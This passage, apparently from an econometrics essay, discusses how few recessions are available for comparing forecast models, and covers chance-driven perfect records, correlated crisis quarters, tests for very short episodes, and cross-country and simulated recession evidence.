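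The dynamic model beat the BVAR for 15 of the 20 series in normal times, 15 in 2008–09 and 9 in 2020–21. It beat the BVAR in all three periods for only five series: wages, producer prices and three interest-rate spreads. All three spreads subtract the federal funds rate from another interest rate, so they are not three separate successes. The paper concludes that its factor models have clear advantages in both crises. That is right for interest rates and spreads, but the dynamic model was less accurate than the benchmark for GDP in both crises.

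Dividing results by period also leaves few forecasts in each comparison. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) compares six models of Canadian inflation over four periods and four horizons, but seven of the sixteen possible comparisons contain fewer than three forecasts. The test began in September 2020, so the only usable comparison for the pandemic, at one month ahead, covers at most four months. ARIMA had the lowest RMSE in that comparison, at 0.236 points, against 0.243 for a form of gradient boosting.

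In the periods with enough data, Agyekum's model rankings depended more on the forecast horizon than on economic conditions. ARIMA was the most accurate one month ahead, whether inflation was rising or falling, and tree-based methods were the most accurate six and twelve months ahead.

### How easily luck produces a perfect record

Suppose a model is no better than its rival and each has an even chance of being more accurate in any given recession. The chance that the model wins in all three of the usual test periods is

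$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = \tfrac18 .$$

That is not very unlikely, and economists rarely test only one model. If they compare $m$ such models with a benchmark over $n$ recessions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one wins every time is

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^m .$$

| Recessions | A given model with no advantage wins all | At least one of ten wins all |
|---|---|---|
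| 3 | 12.5% | 74% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 4% |

If ten models with no merit each have an independent, even chance of beating a benchmark in any one recession, at least one of them will probably beat it in all three crises. Reducing the chance of such a perfect record to below 5% would take eight recessions, or more than fifty years of data at the recent US rate.

The 74% figure is too high if the models are similar, because similar models tend to win and lose together. If all ten were identical, the chance would be one in eight. But a single lucky result would then make all ten look good, and a reader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

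Winning all three recessions is still some evidence that a model is better. Suppose one model in five is truly better and wins 70% of recessions, while the others win half. The better model has a 34% chance of winning all three, compared with 12.5% for each of the others. A model that wins all three therefore has about a 41% chance of being truly better, up from 20% beforehand. But a better model will still lose at least one of the three about two times in three, so one loss is weak grounds for rejecting it.

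The survey data contain an extreme case of luck. Among SPF respondents who made at least four forecasts in Wieland and Wolters's 1990–92 window, the best had an RMSE of only 0.08 points for growth four quarters ahead, compared with an average of 2.01 and a worst of 8.54. Nobody can reliably predict quarterly growth that precisely a year in advance, but when dozens of forecasters make only a few forecasts each, someone can come very close by chance.

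### Why many quarters are still few crises

Counting quarters instead of recessions makes a sample look larger. Three crises of six quarters each provide 18 observations, but the quarters within a crisis share causes. A model with no information about bank losses will probably make similar mistakes throughout a banking crisis.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Take $k$ crises of $m$ quarters each. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in the gap between two models' errors that is common to a whole crisis. The quarters then carry about as much information as

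$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. If half the variation is common, 18 quarters from three crises are worth about five independent observations. If 80% is common, they are worth fewer than four. Monthly data don't solve the problem, because however large $m$ becomes, the total can't exceed $k/\rho$. With three crises and half the variation in common, the limit is six.

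The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test can miss the dependence between quarters of the same crisis. For forecasts one quarter ahead, its usual formula leaves out covariances between quarters, so each quarter of a crisis counts as separate evidence.

### Tests for very short episodes

A crisis can also be too short and too extreme for that test to work at all. Suppose two models are equally accurate except in one quarter, when their squared errors differ by a huge amount $D$. Over $n$ quarters, the average difference is $D/n$. Its standard error is also about $D/n$, because the same quarter produces nearly all the variation. The test statistic is therefore close to

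$$\frac{D/n}{D/n} = 1 ,$$

well short of the usual threshold of 1.96, however large $D$ is. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a general version of this result.

They illustrate it by comparing the SPF's estimate of current-quarter growth in the dollar value of US output with a forecast of zero every quarter, which should be easy to beat. From 2000 to 2019, the SPF's RMSE was 0.37 points and the zero forecast's was 1.66, a highly significant difference with a test statistic of −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 raised the RMSEs to 0.59 and 3.77. This increased the SPF's relative advantage, but the statistic shrank to −1.92, short of the 2.03 in absolute value needed for significance in this test.

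Iacone and colleagues propose two alternatives. If the date of the crisis is known, the economist measures how far, during the crisis quarters, the gap between the two forecasts' errors moved from its average, and squares the result. She does the same for stretches of equal length in the calm period. If the crisis figure is larger than 95% of the calm ones, she concludes that the gap changed. For the three quarters of 2020, the figure was 7,576 and the threshold was 10.9.

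If the date of a possible change is unknown, she compares the largest gap in a later period with the largest gap in an earlier, stable period. If nothing has changed, the largest gap overall is equally likely to fall in any quarter. With 80 earlier quarters and three later ones, the chance that it falls in the later period and raises a false alarm is 3/83, or 3.6%. In the SPF example, the largest gap was 96.84 in 2020 and 6.03 before then.

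In simulations with 80 periods, Iacone and colleagues gave one forecaster much noisier information in the last period only. When they multiplied the variance of the noise by eight, the known-date test detected the change 67% of the time and the other method 61%. The Diebold-Mariano test rejected equal accuracy only 3% of the time, less often than expected by chance alone. The new tests rarely detected the opposite change. When one forecaster's information briefly became much better, the known-date test detected it only about 2% of the time.

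The tests must also assume that conditions, including the usual size of the errors, were stable in the calm period. How the economist measures those errors can change the result. In the 2020 example, one version of the test used the crisis quarters themselves to estimate normal variation, which made the crisis look ordinary, so the test found no change.

These tests can show that the gap between two forecasts was unusual in 2020, but not that the same forecast will be better in the next crisis, because they examine only one crisis. Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such brief periods out of the main comparison.

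### A recession result that rests on two quarters

*Words Matter*, which compares company filings with an index of financial conditions, shows how little evidence a recession score can provide. It forecasts the level that growth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and its accuracy measure penalises a forecast heavily when growth falls below that level. The text-based forecast scored 31.4% better over the whole test and 11.8% better in recessions, where the p-value was 0.251.

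The paper describes the recession sample as covering 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, but the published figures suggest that it contained only two quarters, presumably the first two of 2020. The test statistic of −0.992 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.251 with two observations, but about 0.17 with eleven, roughly the number of quarters in all three recessions. The model also needed twenty years of data before its first forecast, so the earlier recessions probably fell in the period used to fit it.

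The statistic is almost exactly one, the value that a single dominant quarter produces. The 11.8% advantage therefore probably reflects the second quarter of 2020. It gives almost no evidence of how the method would have performed in 2001 or 2008, though it doesn't prove that the text is useless in recessions.

### Recessions in other countries

The quickest way to find more recessions is to look at other countries. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) uses forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts any fall in output over a calendar year as a recession, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years.

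In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast predicted a fall in output in only five of the 153 cases. The table shows how these forecasts changed as the recessions approached.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 |
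| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 |

The IMF did about as poorly, foreseeing six recessions in April of the year before. Its forecasts hardly count as separate evidence, because their errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the other set.

The 153 cases are also less independent than they seem. Forty of them fell in 2009, when the financial crisis spread around the world, and 1998–99, 2008–09 and 2012–13 account for 98, nearly two thirds. Some countries also appear repeatedly during one long slump, as Greece does every year from 2008 to 2013. If half the variation across countries in 2009 was common to all of them, then by the formula above, those forty recessions count as about two independent ones.

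The finding that forecasters usually miss recessions a year ahead would hold even if the data contained far fewer independent episodes. If there were only 15, and forecasters had foreseen none of them, the true chance of foreseeing a recession a year ahead would probably be below 18%. That is much less precise than the 3% implied by five successes in 153, but it is still well under half. Fifteen episodes would be too few to establish a small difference between two models.

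The larger sample also helps to separate explanations that data from a single country can't. An and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, so the difficulty of predicting those recessions probably doesn't explain it. Forecasters also missed strong booms. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast for that year's growth was about 1.5 percentage points too low. Reluctance to give clients bad news can't explain that error, though a general reluctance to depart from normal forecasts could.

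The drawback of the larger sample is that its cases differ. Emerging economies had 67 of the recessions, and forecasts for them made the previous April were too high by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 4.7 for advanced economies. An and colleagues say late or poor data may be one reason forecasters miss recessions in general. A US model with detailed monthly indicators may not face that problem, so it could be more useful for forecasting US recessions than its results in other countries suggest.

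### How much similarity is worth giving up

An economist has to weigh a few close cases against many distant ones. Suppose a model's advantage over its rival varies from recession to recession with a standard deviation of 2 points. An average over three US recessions has an expected squared error of $2^2/3 = 1.33$ as an estimate of the model's usual advantage in the United States. An average over thirty independent foreign recessions has an expected squared error of

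$$\frac{2^2}{30} + \delta^2 = 0.13 + \delta^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the model's usual advantage abroad and in the United States. The foreign sample gives the better estimate if $\delta$ is less than about 1.1 points. If the thirty recessions overlap so much that they are worth only six, $\delta$ has to be below about 0.8.

Three US recessions are too few to estimate $\delta$ well, so the choice depends partly on economic judgement. Foreign evidence should transfer better when the question concerns something shared across countries, such as forecasters' slowness to revise their forecasts. Relying on it is riskier for a model built around US mortgages or Federal Reserve policy. For a model with a credit channel, a few foreign banking crises may be more relevant than a larger number of recessions caused by falling export prices or political turmoil.

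### Longer history and simulated crises

A longer history offers more recessions in the same country. The NBER's dates go back to 1854 and include 34 recessions, compared with nine since 1960. But the Federal Reserve opened only in 1914, federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, and the dollar was tied to gold for much of the period. An important relation can fail within a couple of years, as the one between money and spending did in the early 1980s, so anyone using evidence from the nineteenth century needs a strong argument that it still applies.

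Older data are also worse. Official quarterly GDP figures begin in 1947, and economists rely on later reconstructions for earlier years. Records of the data forecasters had at the time don't go back even that far. Wieland and Wolters had to start their 1980 window later than they wanted because some of the data vintages they needed were missing. A test on earlier recessions would usually have to use revised figures.

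Long history is most useful for simple models with few inputs, such as one that forecasts output from interest rates and past output. It can also include events that the recent record lacks. For example, no US recession since 1960 has lasted as long as the one that began in 1929.

Economists can simulate as many crises as they want. Iacone and colleagues created 10,000 artificial histories for each case they studied. They chose when one forecast became less accurate, so they could count how often each test detected the change. This check isn't possible with real data because nobody knows the true difference in accuracy between two forecasts.

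Simulated crises are much weaker evidence than real ones about which model to use. If an economist generates them from a DSGE model in which falling asset prices restrict lending, a forecasting model with the same mechanism will probably win. If the simulated shocks disappear after one quarter, models with long lags will do badly. Simulating ten thousand such crises shows very precisely what one set of assumptions implies, but it doesn't make those assumptions any more likely to be true.

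Simulated recessions can still show how a model fails. An economist can double the length of a slump, remove the rebound or cut the link between unemployment and loan defaults, then see when the forecasts become unreliable. If a model works only when output recovers within two quarters, a test on 2020 alone would miss that weakness.
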